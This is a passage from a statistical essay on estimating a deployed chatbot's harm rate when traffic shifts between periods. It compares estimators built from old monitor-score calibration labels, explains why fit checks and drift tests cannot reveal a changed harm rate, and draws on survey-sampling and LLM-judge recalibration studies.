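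The share of the rise in harm attributed to new traffic depends on the order of the subtraction, so the 74% figure does not show how much of the rise new traffic caused. Using $\int m_1\,dF_0$ as the intermediate term would attribute 86% to traffic, because each extra medium-scoring turn would then count at the later, higher harm rate. The order used here is convenient because it isolates the part of the error that an evaluator can remove with later scores alone.

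To remove that part, the evaluator applies the old fit to the new traffic: estimate the harm rate in each bin from the calibration sample, then weight the bins by their later shares. The expected estimate is $\int m_0\,dF_1$, or 0.786%, and only the rate term remains:

$$\int m_0\,dF_1 - \theta_1 = \int (m_0-m_1)\,dF_1 = -0.170 \text{ points}.$$

This large improvement isn't guaranteed. Suppose the developer had noticed the new questions about medicines and retrained the chatbot to answer the riskiest ones more carefully, so that the harm rate in the high bin fell from 20% to 4% while the other two bins kept their old rates. The true later rate would be 0.306%. Carrying the old rate forward would then be almost right, because the two terms would nearly cancel, while the old fit would still give 0.786%, more than twice the true rate. I think this case is plausible, since developers often fix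 a problem because it is becoming more common.

With old labels and any set of predictions $m(s)$, the difference estimator has expected value $\int m\,dF_1 + \int (m_0-m)\,dF_0$. Write $\delta_0$ and $\delta_1$ for the mean residuals in the two periods, so that $\delta_0 = \int (m_0-m)\,dF_0$ and $\delta_1 = \int (m_1-m)\,dF_1$. Since $\theta_1 = \int m\,dF_1 + \delta_1$, the bias is

$$\delta_0 - \delta_1 .$$

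Suppose the developer uses the monitor's raw scores, which are 0.001, 0.03 and 0.30 in the three bins, as predicted probabilities of harm. They overstate the earlier harm rate in every bin, and by the most in the high bin, where they predict 30% instead of 20%. The average score is 0.660% over the earlier traffic and 1.490% over the later traffic. The mean residual, which is the harm rate minus the average score, is 0.308 − 0.660 = −0.352 points in the earlier period and 0.956 − 1.490 = −0.534 points in the later period. The estimator adds the earlier residual to the later average score and gives 1.490 − 0.352 = 1.138%, which is 0.182 points too high.

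That bias is smaller than the errors behind it. It splits in the same way as before:

$$\delta_0-\delta_1 = \int (m_0-m)\,d(F_0-F_1) + \int (m_0-m_1)\,dF_1 .$$

The traffic term is now +0.352 points, because more of the later turns fall in bins where the scores greatly overstate harm. It matches the size of the old mean residual only by coincidence. The rate term is still −0.170 points, because the medium bin became more dangerous, which the old labels don't reflect. The two errors partly cancel. If the medium bin's harm rate had stayed at 1%, the true rate would have been 0.786% and the estimate would have been too high by the full 0.352 points. If it had risen to about 3.1%, the estimate would have been exactly right. Because the estimate becomes more accurate as the medium bin's harm rate rises from 1% to 3.1%, a small error on one occasion doesn't show that the estimator is reliable.

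The other two estimators are special cases of this one. Predicting the same constant for every turn gives the old rate carried forward, and setting $m = m_0$ gives the old fit on new traffic. The traffic term is zero whenever the predictions are wrong by the same amount at every score, so using the old labels to convert raw scores into harm rates removes it. Importance weighting the old residuals to match the later mix of scores also removes it. Neither step changes the rate term.

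### Tuning and pooling do not remove the bias

In the example, the least-squares slope of harm on raw score is about 0.65 in the earlier period. The average score rises by 0.83 between the periods, so the regression estimate is 0.308 + 0.65 × 0.83, or about 0.845%. This is the closest estimate to the truth, but partly by luck. A straight line doesn't quite fit the three bins, and the resulting error of +0.059 percentage points on the new traffic offsets some of the −0.170 percentage points from the changed harm rate.

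Errors in the slope also matter more here than they do within one period. The slope now multiplies a real difference of 0.83 points between the sample's average score and the population's, rather than a small chance difference. The usual formula for the regression estimator would give a standard error of 0.052 points, but allowing for uncertainty in the slope gives 0.149 points, nearly three times as much.

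Mozer derives the same expression, $\delta_0-\delta_1$, for a two-arm randomised trial. A language model scores everyone's essays, and the researcher corrects both arms with one average residual pooled from all the human-scored essays. If the model's average error differs between the arms, the estimated treatment effect is biased by the difference. Collecting more labels doesn't shrink this bias, because it doesn't depend on sample size.

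Suppose the evaluator adds labels for 500 random later turns and computes one average residual from all 10,500 labels. About 95% of the labels come from the earlier period, so by the same algebra the bias with raw scores only falls from 0.182 to 0.173 points. Emmenegger and colleagues likewise warn that, in evaluations covering many related tasks, averaging corrections across tasks causes bias if the errors differ even mildly. They also considered applying the pooled correction first and then correcting the result with the target task's own labels, but the pooled correction cancels out, leaving the ordinary estimate from the target's labels.

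### More old labels make the interval worse

Random error is a separate matter from bias, and it also changes when the evaluator applies the old fit to new traffic. If $n_b$ is the number of calibration turns in bin $b$, the variance of the old-fit estimate is

$$\sum_b w_1(b)^2\,\frac{m_0(b)\,[1-m_0(b)]}{n_b} .$$

With 9,000, 900 and 100 turns in the three bins, the standard error of the later period's estimate is 0.133 percentage points, compared with 0.052 for the earlier period using the same fitted rates. Most of the increase comes from the high bin. Its share of traffic tripled, so its contribution to the variance grew ninefold and is now 81% of the total. The later estimate therefore depends mainly on 100 turns from the earlier period, about 20 of which were harmful.

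A typical 95% interval from the old fit is 0.786% plus or minus 0.26 points, or 0.53% to 1.05%. It contains the true 0.956%. But the interval's centre varies from sample to sample around 0.786%, and many intervals will miss on the low side. If an estimate is roughly normal with bias $b$ and standard error $\mathrm{SE}$, the chance that its 95% interval covers the truth is

$$\Phi\!\left(1.96-\frac{|b|}{\mathrm{SE}}\right)-\Phi\!\left(-1.96-\frac{|b|}{\mathrm{SE}}\right),$$

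where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. For the old fit, the bias is 1.28 standard errors, and the coverage is about 75%.

Now suppose the developer labels 100,000 earlier turns. The standard error falls to 0.042 percentage points, and a typical interval runs from 0.70% to 0.87%. The bias is still 0.170 points, which is now about four standard errors, so coverage falls to about 2%.

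| Estimator | Expected estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error, 10,000 old labels | Coverage, 10,000 old labels | Coverage, 100,000 old labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rate carried forward | 0.308% | −0.648 | 0.055 | about 0% | about 0% |
| Old fit on new traffic | 0.786% | −0.170 | 0.133 | 75% | 2% |
| Difference, raw scores | 1.138% | +0.182 | 0.053 | 7% | about 0% |
| Regression, raw scores | 0.845% | −0.111 | 0.149 | 88% | 34% |

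The true later rate is 0.956%. The old fit and the difference estimator have almost the same size of bias, but their coverage differs by a factor of ten. The difference estimator has the smaller standard error, which is normally an advantage, but here it makes the intervals too narrow to include the true rate.

The extra labels reduce the old fit's root-mean-square error, which combines bias and random error, from 0.216 to 0.175 points. But they make the interval worse, because old labels only provide information about $\int m_0\,dF_1$, the later rate if harm rates had not changed. Adding more narrows the interval around that value instead of the actual later rate. In the example, the bias equals the standard error at about 6,100 old labels. With more labels than that, the bias, which the interval leaves out, is larger than the standard error, which it includes.

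Wilkins-Reeves, Darmon and Sinha (2026, *Estimate Level Adjustment For Inference With Proxies Under Random Distribution Shifts*) found the same pattern in simulations. They estimated how common a yes-or-no outcome was in a target domain (such as a time period, website or experiment) that had no labels, using imperfect predictions and labelled data from other domains. Each domain had its own mix of features, and in some runs the relation between features and outcome also varied. With smaller samples, intervals from the difference estimator, which used labels from the other domains, contained the true rate more often than intervals from the raw predictions. The difference estimator's coverage got worse as the samples grew.

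Weighting the residuals to match the target's features brought coverage close to 95% when only the features had shifted. When the relation between features and outcome also varied, bias remained regardless of the weights. The researchers used the true weights, so estimation error in the weights cannot explain this bias. They also centred the labelled domains on the target and averaged the corrections over several of them, which lets some errors offset one another. An evaluator with labels from a single earlier period cannot average in this way.

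They also tested uncorrected predictions on real reader comments on news articles, from the Civil Comments dataset. They used a text classifier's average score to estimate how common toxic comments were on each of 25 publications. The resulting 95% intervals were half as wide as the intervals from human labels, and overlapped them for only 64% of publications. Overlap is an easier test to pass than coverage, since two intervals can overlap even when one of them misses the true rate. The result shows that a narrow interval can be very misleading, but it concerns differences between publications, so it doesn't measure how fast a classifier's errors change over time.

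### Planning a new sample from old data

It is safer to use old labels to decide how many new ones to collect. An evaluator who labels a random sample of later turns no longer needs $m_0$ and $m_1$ to agree, but must still choose the sample size before seeing any of the new labels. The usual formula for the sample size depends on the variance of the outcome. For a yes-or-no label that variance is $\theta(1-\theta)$, so it changes when the harm rate changes.

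In the example, the variance of a single label is 0.00307 in the earlier period and 0.00947 in the later one, or 3.1 times as large. A developer who wants a standard error of 0.05 percentage points and relies on the earlier variance would plan to collect about 12,300 labels. With that many labels from the later period, the standard error of their mean is 0.088 points, 1.76 times the planned figure. Reaching 0.05 points would take about 37,900 labels. For rare harms, $1-\theta$ is close to 1, so the ratio of the actual to the planned standard error is roughly $\sqrt{\theta_1/\theta_0}$, whatever the sample size.

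This mistake reduces precision but need not mislead anyone. If the developer calculates the standard error from the new labels, the interval will be wider than they hoped. But if they copy the planned standard error into the final report, the interval would cover the true rate only about 74% of the time, even though its centre is unbiased.

Whether the sample is too small depends on how the developer states the goal. Relative to the rate itself, the planned standard error was 16% (0.05 out of 0.308), while the achieved one is 9% (0.088 out of 0.956). A developer who only needs to know the rate to within a certain percentage of its value therefore has more labels than necessary. For that goal, the sample may be too small if the harm rate falls. If the two periods were reversed, a sample planned for a relative standard error of 10% would have one of nearly 18%, because it would contain far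 fewer harmful turns than planned.

The problem remains if the developer uses the old bin rates as predictions and corrects them with residuals from the new sample. The estimate's variance then depends on the variance of the residuals, which also roughly triples, from 0.00267 to 0.00831. Most of the increase comes from traffic moving into the medium and high bins, where it is hardest to predict which turns are harmful. The new mix of scores would have raised the residual variance to 0.00664 even if each bin's harm rate had stayed the same.

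Predictions in the medium bin are 1% when the true rate is 2%. This gap would bias an uncorrected average prediction by 0.170 percentage points, but it directly accounts for less than 0.2% of the later residual variance. The error therefore matters little once the evaluator has new labels, though it would severely distort an estimate built on old ones.

### Anticipated variance

Survey statisticians face this planning problem in every repeated survey, since they must choose a sample using last year's data. They call the quantity they minimise the anticipated variance. According to Bueno and Hedlin (2020), in *A method to find an efficient and robust sampling strategy*, Isaki and Fuller introduced the word "anticipated" in 1982 for an error that the statistician calculates before sampling, from prior information alone. It is the average squared difference between the estimate and the realised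 value, taken over both the random choice of sample and a superpopulation model for the labels:

$$\mathrm{AV} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{sample}}\big[(\hat\theta-\theta_{1,N})^2\big].$$

For the difference estimator with selection probabilities $\pi_i$, and with labels that are independent given their scores, this becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{sample}}\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in L}\frac{m_1(s_i)-m(s_i)}{\pi_i}\right) + \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\frac{1}{\pi_i}-1\right)m_1(s_i)\,[1-m_1(s_i)] .$$

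The variance on the left comes from wrong predictions and is zero if $m = m_1$. The sum on the right comes from the scatter of labels around their expected values, which remains even with perfect predictions. Bueno and Hedlin call these two aspects of the model its trend and its spread. In most surveys, a statistician can get one right and the other wrong. But with yes-or-no labels, the harm rate at each score determines the spread, so a planner who uses $m_0$ in place of $m_1$ will usually get both wrong.

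*On the two-phase framework for joint model and design-based inference* notes that calculating the total variance requires conditions on the superpopulation model that survey statisticians would rather avoid, including at least some form of independence. Turns in a deployment can vary independently around a given harm rate, but a new system prompt changes that rate for many turns at once. The anticipated variance covers only the independent variation, and it assumes the planner's model is correct.

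The spread matters even more when the statistician also uses it to choose the selection probabilities. If the model is correct, the best fixed-size design selects each unit with a probability proportional to its assumed standard deviation. To test what happens when that assumption is wrong, Bueno and Hedlin simulated populations of 5,000 units, drew samples of 500, and let the standard deviation grow as a power of a known size variable. With the right power, a stratified sample, which divides the units into groups and samples at random within each, was 57 to 83% as efficient as this design.

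The design that was optimal under the assumed exponent often lost its advantage when that exponent was wrong. Misjudging the exponent by 0.25 raised the design's mean squared error by 29 to 43%. When the planner assumed an exponent of 1 and the true value was 0.5, its mean squared error was 2.8 times as large as with the correct exponent, and the stratified design was 86% more efficient. The wrong model made the estimates less precise but did not bias them.

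Their real example shows how much precision can be lost. They planned a sample of 1,000 homes to estimate the total value of 681,276 residential properties in Bogotá in 2017, and they knew the built-up area of each property. A sample from 2010 suggested that the standard deviation grew with the square of the area. Selecting homes on that basis gave a mean squared error almost 1,000 times that of a stratified design. The error was also about 800 times what they got from the same kind of design with naive guesses instead of the 2010 figures, though the two versions also used different regression models.

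A likely reason is that squaring the area gives small homes a tiny chance of selection. A home with a quarter of another's area has a sixteenth of its chance, so if it is sampled, the estimator gives its residual sixteen times the weight. A few such homes can dominate the total. The example does not show whether the property market had changed since 2010 or the old sample had been misleading from the start. The damage is the same in both cases, and in practice the planner cannot tell which one applies.

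Čiginas, Burakauskaitė and Kim (2026), in *Toward design-based inference for data integration*, start with an existing set of labelled units that were not chosen at random, such as volunteers or an incomplete administrative file. They count those units exactly as they are and draw a random sample from the rest of the population. They also use the first set as a pilot, modelling from its residuals how variance grows with the expected outcome, and use that model to set the selection probabilities for the random sample. The design is optimal in large samples only if the same means and variances hold among the units outside the pilot. If they do not, the estimate still converges to the truth and its standard error is still valid.

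An earlier calibration sample can serve as a pilot in the same way, by guiding which later turns an evaluator labels. This risks only wasting some of the labeling budget, provided every later turn keeps a reasonable chance of selection. Using the earlier labels in place of later ones risks the bias of 0.170 points, which would not show up in any standard error.

To limit the waste, Bueno and Hedlin propose planning for a range of models instead of one. The statistician puts a probability distribution $h$ on the model's true parameters $\beta$, centred on the old estimates and wide enough to reflect doubts about them. Each candidate design then gets a risk, which is its expected mean squared error averaged over that distribution:

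$$R = \int h(\beta)\,\mathrm{MSE}(\beta)\,d\beta .$$

In the Bogotá example, the stratified design did better on this measure with both the 2010 figures and the naive guesses, so using it would have prevented the thousandfold loss. The choice of $h$ is subjective, but it affects only the design, not the validity of the final estimate.

The same reasoning applies to the number of labels. Suppose the developer in the worked example thinks it equally likely that the harm rate has stayed at 0.308% or tripled to about 0.956%. The average of the two outcome variances is 0.00627, so a target standard error of 0.05 percentage points requires about 25,000 labels, twice as many as the developer would calculate from the old data alone. With that many labels, the standard error would be 0.035 points if the rate had not changed and 0.062 points if it had tripled. The developer has to decide to pay for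 the extra labels before seeing any sign that the rate has changed.

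## Why good fit on the earlier data does not reveal the shift

An evaluator usually checks how well a working model fits before relying on it. If the developer in the worked example takes each bin's harm rate from the calibration sample, the model will pass every standard check, but its estimate of the later harm rate will average 0.786% when the true rate is 0.956%. The checks use only earlier turns and labels, so their results would be the same whatever happened afterwards.

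### What the usual checks measure

The mean residual estimates the average error of the predictions over the earlier traffic. For many common models it is uninformative even about that, because fitting the model forces it to zero. Least squares chooses $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise $\sum_i (y_i-\alpha-\beta x_i)^2$, where $x_i$ is a feature such as the monitor score. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to the intercept $\alpha$ is zero:

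$$-2\sum_{i}(y_i-\hat\alpha-\hat\beta x_i)=0 .$$

The sum is the total of the residuals, so their mean is zero too.

Logistic regression, which is more common for yes-or-no labels, predicts $p_i = 1/(1+e^{-(\alpha+\beta x_i)})$ and maximises the log-likelihood

$$\sum_i \left[\,y_i(\alpha+\beta x_i)-\log\!\left(1+e^{\alpha+\beta x_i}\right)\right].$$

The derivative of $\log(1+e^{\eta})$ is $1/(1+e^{-\eta})$, which is the predicted probability. Setting the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ to zero therefore gives

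$$\sum_i (y_i-\hat p_i)=0 .$$

Both results require only that the model has an intercept and that the fit reaches its optimum. They hold even if the model is wrong, and their derivation uses nothing from the later period. For the same reason, a model with a separate intercept for each bin has a mean residual of zero in every bin.

A residual plot shows the average residual at different scores, or at different values of another feature such as topic, so it can reveal errors that cancel in the overall mean. For the monitor's raw scores of 0.001, 0.03 and 0.30, the average residuals are about −0.1, −2 and −10 percentage points, so the plot would show that the scores overstate harm in all three bins.

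A calibration curve presents similar information by grouping turns with similar predictions and plotting the share that were harmful. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, stress that calibration depends on the distribution of cases as well as on the model. They define the calibration error for a set of cases $D$ as

$$\mathrm{CE}_D=\mathbb{E}_D\big|\,\mathbb{E}_D[y\mid m(s)]-m(s)\,\big| .$$

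$D$ appears in both expectations. The bin rates have zero calibration error over the earlier traffic. Their error is 0.17 points over the later traffic, because 17% of those turns fall in a bin where the prediction is one point too low.

The Hosmer–Lemeshow test turns the calibration curve into a significance test. The analyst sorts units by predicted risk into groups, often ten, and compares the number of harmful units $O_g$ in each group with the number the model predicts, $E_g$. With $n_g$ units in group $g$, the statistic is

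$$H=\sum_g \frac{(O_g-E_g)^2}{E_g\,(1-E_g/n_g)} .$$

The raw scores give predicted counts of 9, 27 and 30 harmful turns, while a typical calibration sample has about 2, 9 and 20. $H$ is about 23, well above the 5% threshold of 7.8 for three groups with fixed predictions, so the test correctly rejects the scores. If the developer replaces the scores with the sample's own bin rates, the predicted counts equal the observed counts and $H$ falls to zero.

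$R^2$ is the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions explain. It is only 13% in the example, but a low $R^2$ doesn't bias an estimate of the harm rate.

Cross-validation repeatedly fits the model to part of the sample and tests it on the rest. This exposes overfitting, which the other checks can miss when they reuse the data the model was fitted to. But every part of the sample comes from the earlier period, so cross-validation estimates how well the model would predict new turns from that period.

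| Measure for the old bin rates | Earlier period | Later period, medium bin still at 1% | Later period, medium bin at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean residual (points) | 0 | 0 | +0.170 |
| Calibration error (points) | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |
| $R^2$ | 13.0% | 14.8% | 12.2% |
| Mean squared error | 0.0027 | 0.0066 | 0.0083 |

Without later labels, the evaluator can calculate only the earlier period's figures. Even with later labels, the table shows that $R^2$ and squared error would be poor ways to detect the shift. $R^2$ barely changes when the medium bin's harm rate doubles, while the new mix of scores more than doubles the squared error even if every bin's harm rate stays the same.

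### Two worlds with the same data

Later scores are often available, but the evaluator cannot detect the problem by combining them with the earlier labels without making further assumptions. Two worlds could have the same earlier period and the same later mix of scores, but different later harm rates. In World A, the medium bin's later harm rate is still 1%, so the overall rate is 0.786%. In World B, the medium bin's rate is 2%, so the overall rate is 0.956%.

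Let $D_0$ be the earlier labelled sample and $S_1$ the later scores. The worlds differ only in the later labels, which the evaluator doesn't have, so

$$P_A(D_0,S_1)=P_B(D_0,S_1).$$

Any test is a rule that raises an alarm for some values of $D_0$ and $S_1$, so it has the same chance of raising one in both worlds. If the evaluator designs it to give false alarms only 5% of the time in World A, it will detect the change in World B only 5% of the time. Collecting more old labels or more later scores doesn't alter this.

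The same argument limits estimates and intervals. Any estimate $t$, in percentage points, satisfies

$$|t-0.786|+|t-0.956|\ge 0.170 ,$$

so it is wrong by at least 0.085 points in one of the worlds. An interval that covers the truth at least 95% of the time in both worlds must contain both rates at least 90% of the time, and is then at least 0.170 points wide. Yet with 100,000 old labels, the 95% interval from the old fit is usually about that wide in total and centred near 0.786%, so it rarely includes the World B rate.

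Afrin and Shihab prove a general version for calibration. In their construction, every case in the new domain has the same features and the same score, and the probability of a positive label is either 1/4 for all of them or 3/4 for all of them. A procedure with no labels from the new domain must give the same prediction either way, so its calibration error is at least 1/4 under one of the two probabilities.

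The proof needs only two worlds, but the earlier data are consistent with many more. If the medium bin's later harm rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, while the other bins kept their old rates, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.616% to 17.6%. Narrowing that range requires an assumption about how far harm rates can move.

The two worlds must match on everything the evaluator has recorded. In the worked example, the medium bin became more dangerous because it contained more questions about combining prescription drugs. An evaluator who reads the later questions could notice this. But the questions would not show whether the chatbot still answers each kind as safely as before, so two worlds that differ in how safely it answers would be just as hard to tell apart.

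Bahi (2026), in *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, found that a classifier's accuracy on new data can be hard to estimate without labels. The paper studies networks that classify items connected in a graph, such as papers linked by citations. In its theoretical model, knowing the classifier's accuracy on a new graph is enough to repair the confidence scores with one adjustment. The best single adjustment, chosen with the true labels, restored calibration on all five real graphs Bahi tested. A method that estimated accuracy without labels worked fairly well on synthetic data but was unreliable on the real graphs.

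### Drift tests on scores

A drift test compares the distribution of scores in the two periods. Suppose the developer applies a chi-square test to 10,000 earlier scores and 10,000 later ones. With average counts of 9,000, 900 and 100 in the earlier period and 8,000, 1,700 and 300 in the later one, the statistic is about 405, far above the 5% threshold of 6.0. The test clearly detects the change in traffic, but it gives the same result in World A, where the old fit is right, and in World B, where the old fit is too low.

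If the mix of scores stays as it was and only the medium bin's harm rate doubles, the overall harm rate rises from 0.308% to 0.398%, an increase of 29%. The test would still raise an alarm only at its false-alarm rate, however many scores the developer compared, because the distribution of scores has not changed.

The harm rate can also stay almost the same despite a large drift. When the developer retrained the chatbot to handle the riskiest questions more carefully, the mix of scores changed as much as in the worked example, but the overall harm rate only fell from 0.308% to 0.306%.

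Measuring the size of the drift is not much better. A common measure in credit scoring is the population stability index,

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_b\,[w_1(b)-w_0(b)]\,\log\frac{w_1(b)}{w_0(b)} .$$

In the worked example the index is 0.085, and a common rule of thumb treats anything below 0.1 as no meaningful change, yet the harm rate has tripled. The index misses this because it doesn't use harm rates, and a turn in the high bin is a thousand times as likely to be harmful as one in the low bin.

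A better summary of drift would multiply each bin's change in share by its old harm rate and add the results. The sum equals the old fit's later estimate minus the earlier rate, or 0.786 − 0.308 = 0.478 points. This is how much the new mix of scores should change the overall harm rate if the rate at each score has stayed the same. It doesn't test whether the rate at each score has stayed the same.

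### Misfit too small to detect

Survey statisticians met a milder form of this problem within a single population. Their standard example is a simulation that Hansen, Madow and Tepping published in 1983 to criticise model-based estimation. It tested the ratio model, in which an outcome $y$, such as a business's spending, is proportional to a known size $x$. The model-based estimate of the population mean is $\bar X\,\bar y/\bar x$, where $\bar X$ is the population's average size and $\bar y$ and $\bar x$ are unweighted sample averages (J.N.K. Rao's review in Statistics Canada's *Survey Methodology*, 2005).

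In the simulated population, the relation between $y$ and $x$ was a straight line that missed the origin. Valliant, Dever and Kreuter, in *HMT*, the documentation for software that generates such populations, give its form as

$$\mathbb{E}(y)=\alpha+\beta x, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(y)=\sigma^2x^{3/2},$$

with both variables following skewed gamma distributions. Hansen and his colleagues divided the units into strata with roughly equal totals of $x$ and chose near-optimal sample sizes for each stratum. Such a design samples large units at a higher rate, so the sample's average size exceeds the population's.

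The bias follows from the intercept. In a sample with average size $\bar x$, the ratio estimate has expected value $(\alpha+\beta\bar x)\bar X/\bar x$, while the true mean is $\alpha+\beta\bar X$. The difference is

$$\alpha\left(\frac{\bar X}{\bar x}-1\right).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\alpha=0.5$, $\beta=0.25$, and the average size is 10 in the population but 20 in the sample. The true mean is 3.0, but the ratio estimate averages 2.75, about 8% too low, and a larger sample with the same design would have the same bias. Despite this bias, the residuals in the sample sum to zero because the fitted slope is $\bar y/\bar x$. The model-assisted version weights each unit by the inverse of its selection probability, which brings the weighted average size back to about 10 and removes nearly all the bias.

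Brewer and Gregoire (2009), in *Introduction to Survey Sampling*, describe the 1983 simulation's departure from the model as undetectable by most standards. They think the model-based school had an obvious reply, that Royall and Herson had already recommended balanced samples in 1973. If $\bar x=\bar X$, the bias above is zero whatever the intercept. They find it odd that nobody seems to have made this reply at the time. The paper's discussants, and later a book by Valliant, Dorfman and Royall, criticized the simulation on other grounds.

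Balancing the calibration sample helps less when there is a gap in time. The developer could match the later mix of scores by drawing 80%, 17% and 3% of the sample's turns from the three bins, but all the labels would still come from the earlier period. The sample's average would be 0.786% whether the medium bin's later rate was 1% or 2%.

In *Some History of Using Models in Survey Sampling*, Valliant (2025) notes that everyone sampled in the 1983 simulation responded. He argues that statisticians cannot avoid models in real surveys because they cannot control who fails to respond. A later period without labels is an extreme case of nonresponse.

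Lumley (2017), in *Robustness of semiparametric efficiency in nearly-true models for two-phase samples*, calculates how much a hard-to-detect model misfit can worsen an estimate within one population. In a two-phase sample, researchers have cheap measurements (like monitor scores) for everyone and expensive ones (like harm labels) for a random subsample. Lumley compares an efficient estimator, which assumes a regression model is true, with one that relies only on the known sampling probabilities.

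He calls a model nearly true if even the best possible test cannot reliably reject it. That test is designed for the exact form of the misfit, which no real analyst knows in advance. Its power depends on $\kappa$, the distance in standard deviations between the test statistic's average when the model is true and its average when the model is false. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the power is 13% for $\kappa=0.5$, 26% for $\kappa=1$, 64% for $\kappa=2$ and 90% for $\kappa=3$.

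Apart from a common scaling by sample size, the mean squared errors in large samples are

$$\mathrm{MSE}_{\text{model}}=\sigma^2+\kappa^2\rho^2\omega^2, \qquad \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{sampling}}=\sigma^2+\omega^2 .$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the efficient estimator, $\omega^2$ is the reduction in variance from using the model, and $\rho$ measures how directly the misfit affects the estimate. In the worst case, $\rho$ is close to 1 and the model's advantage disappears at about $\kappa=1$, where the best test fails to detect the misfit roughly three times in four. Lumley cautions that this worst case may be unusual. An ordinary misfit may barely affect the quantity of interest, and a crude Horvitz–Thompson estimator may remain much less accurate than the efficient one.

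In his result the bias is $\kappa\rho\omega$, so within one population a misfit that is hard to detect can cause only a limited bias, similar in size to the random error. That limit doesn't hold across a gap in time. The available data have the same distribution in World A and World B, so $\kappa$ is zero and the best possible test has only 5% power, but the true harm rates differ by 0.170 points however large the sample is.

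### An audit of recalibrated language-model judges

Afrin and Shihab's main experiment tests how well a recalibrated grader transfers to new material. They asked language models to judge answers by giving the probability that each was correct. They then fitted a curve to correct those probabilities in one domain and applied it to another. The study covers thirteen judges, answers from two small models, and eight domains, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. Each of the 1,176 transfers combines one judge, one answering model, a source domain and a target domain.

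The main results come from 448 transfers with eight judges. The researchers measured the error of each judge's probabilities with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the probability and the outcome. They compared several corrections, including Platt scaling, which fits a logistic regression with an intercept and a slope, and temperature scaling, which adjusts only how extreme the probabilities are.

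| Correction | Where its labels came from | Average change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | Source domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | Source domain | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | Target domain, 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |

Because a Platt curve has an intercept, the proof above shows that its mean residual is essentially zero on the source items used to fit it. Yet a third of these curves made the judge's probabilities less accurate in the new domain. Temperature scaling has no intercept and can leave a nonzero mean residual in the source domain, but it transferred better, probably because Platt scaling's intercept adapts to the source domain's share of correct answers, which may be very different elsewhere.

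Platt scaling did even worse with four stronger judges, whose original probabilities were more accurate. It increased their error on average and made 55% of transfers worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, showed the same pattern, though one judge is weak evidence of a trend.

The researchers also looked for predictors of a bad transfer. The distance between the source and target score distributions had no clear relation to the error after recalibration. The coefficient was −0.10, with a 95% interval from −0.34 to 0.28, so the study doesn't rule out a moderate relation in either direction. The difference in accuracy between the domains had a correlation of 0.25 with the change in error from Platt scaling, but only 0.09 when another model wrote the answers, and calculating this difference requires labels from the target domain. The only predictor that worked with both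 answering models was the judge's original error on a few labelled target items.

In one controlled test, Afrin and Shihab kept the distribution of scores fixed and reversed the relation between score and correctness, so a drift test on scores could not have detected the change. Reweighting the source data, even with perfect weights, left the Brier score unchanged at 0.314.

This evidence applies only loosely to a harm rate measured over time. Moving from mathematics to summarisation is a much larger change than most deployments see within a few months, and each domain had only 40 items. The Brier score also measures errors on individual answers, which can cancel in an average. The paper gives an extreme example in which half the cases score 1/4 and half score 3/4. If the two groups swap their rates of correct answers, the calibration error rises from 0 to 1/2, but the average score still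 equals the overall rate of correct answers.

### What the old diagnostics are still good for

Checks on the earlier data can still rule out a bad model, such as one that uses the monitor's raw scores as harm rates. Cross-validation also helps to choose between predictors and catch an overfitted one.

The checks can also show where the calibration sample is too small. In the example, it is too small in the high bin, where the harm rate of 20% has a standard error of four percentage points.

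If the calibration sample covers several weeks, the developer can fit the model to the early weeks and test it on the later ones. Unlike ordinary cross-validation, this can reveal that the relation between scores and harm was already changing. But 10,000 labels spread over eight weeks include only about four harmful turns a week, so even a doubling from one week to the next would be hard to distinguish from chance.

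A residual plot may be most useful for finding features that the model should include. A plot by topic could show that, in the earlier medium bin, replies about combining prescription drugs are harmful more often than replies about common painkillers. The developer could then split the bin by topic and count each kind of question in the later traffic. If the chatbot still handles each kind as before, the new estimate averages the correct rate, 0.956%. However, the calibration sample contains only about 180 medium-scoring questions about drug combinations, of which about five received harmful answers. The difference between the two topics' harm rates is 2.5 percentage points with a standard error of 1.3, so a standard significance test would detect it only about half the time.

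## Reweighting the earlier data to match later traffic

A developer can reweight the old labels by splitting the medium bin by topic and counting each kind of question in the later traffic. Labelled turns then count for more if their kind has become more common, and for less if it has become rarer. Survey statisticians do the same when a sample contains too few young people. Reweighting can remove error caused by new traffic, but not error caused by the chatbot failing more often on the same kind of turn.

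### The importance-weighted mean

Let $x$ stand for the recorded features of a turn, such as its monitor score, topic and language. Let $f_0(x)$ and $f_1(x)$ be the shares of turns with those features in the two periods, and $m_0(x)$ and $m_1(x)$ their harm rates. The importance weight is how much more common such turns are in the later period, and the importance-weighted mean multiplies each old label by it:

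$$w(x)=\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}, \qquad \hat\theta_w=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i\in L} w(x_i)\,y_i .$$

The earlier shares cancel in its expected value:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_w]=\sum_x f_0(x)\,\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\,m_0(x)=\sum_x f_1(x)\,m_0(x).$$

This equals $\theta_1$ under two conditions. The first is that there is no conditional shift given the recorded features, so that $m_1(x)=m_0(x)$. The second, called overlap, is that every kind of turn in the later traffic also occurred in the earlier traffic, because otherwise $f_0(x)$ is zero and the weight does not exist. An evaluator can partly check overlap with unlabelled traffic, but needs later labels to check for conditional shift.

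In the worked example, the score bin is the only recorded feature. An average calibration sample gives these figures:

| Score bin | Labelled turns | Harmful turns | Weight | Weighted harmful turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 1.8 | 0.89 | 1.6 |
| Medium | 900 | 9 | 1.89 | 17.0 |
| High | 100 | 20 | 3.00 | 60.0 |
| All | 10,000 | 30.8 | | 78.6 |

The reweighted estimate is 0.786%, the same as applying the old fit to the new bin shares gives. The two estimates are identical in every sample if the developer calculates the weights from the sample's own bin shares, a method survey statisticians call poststratification.

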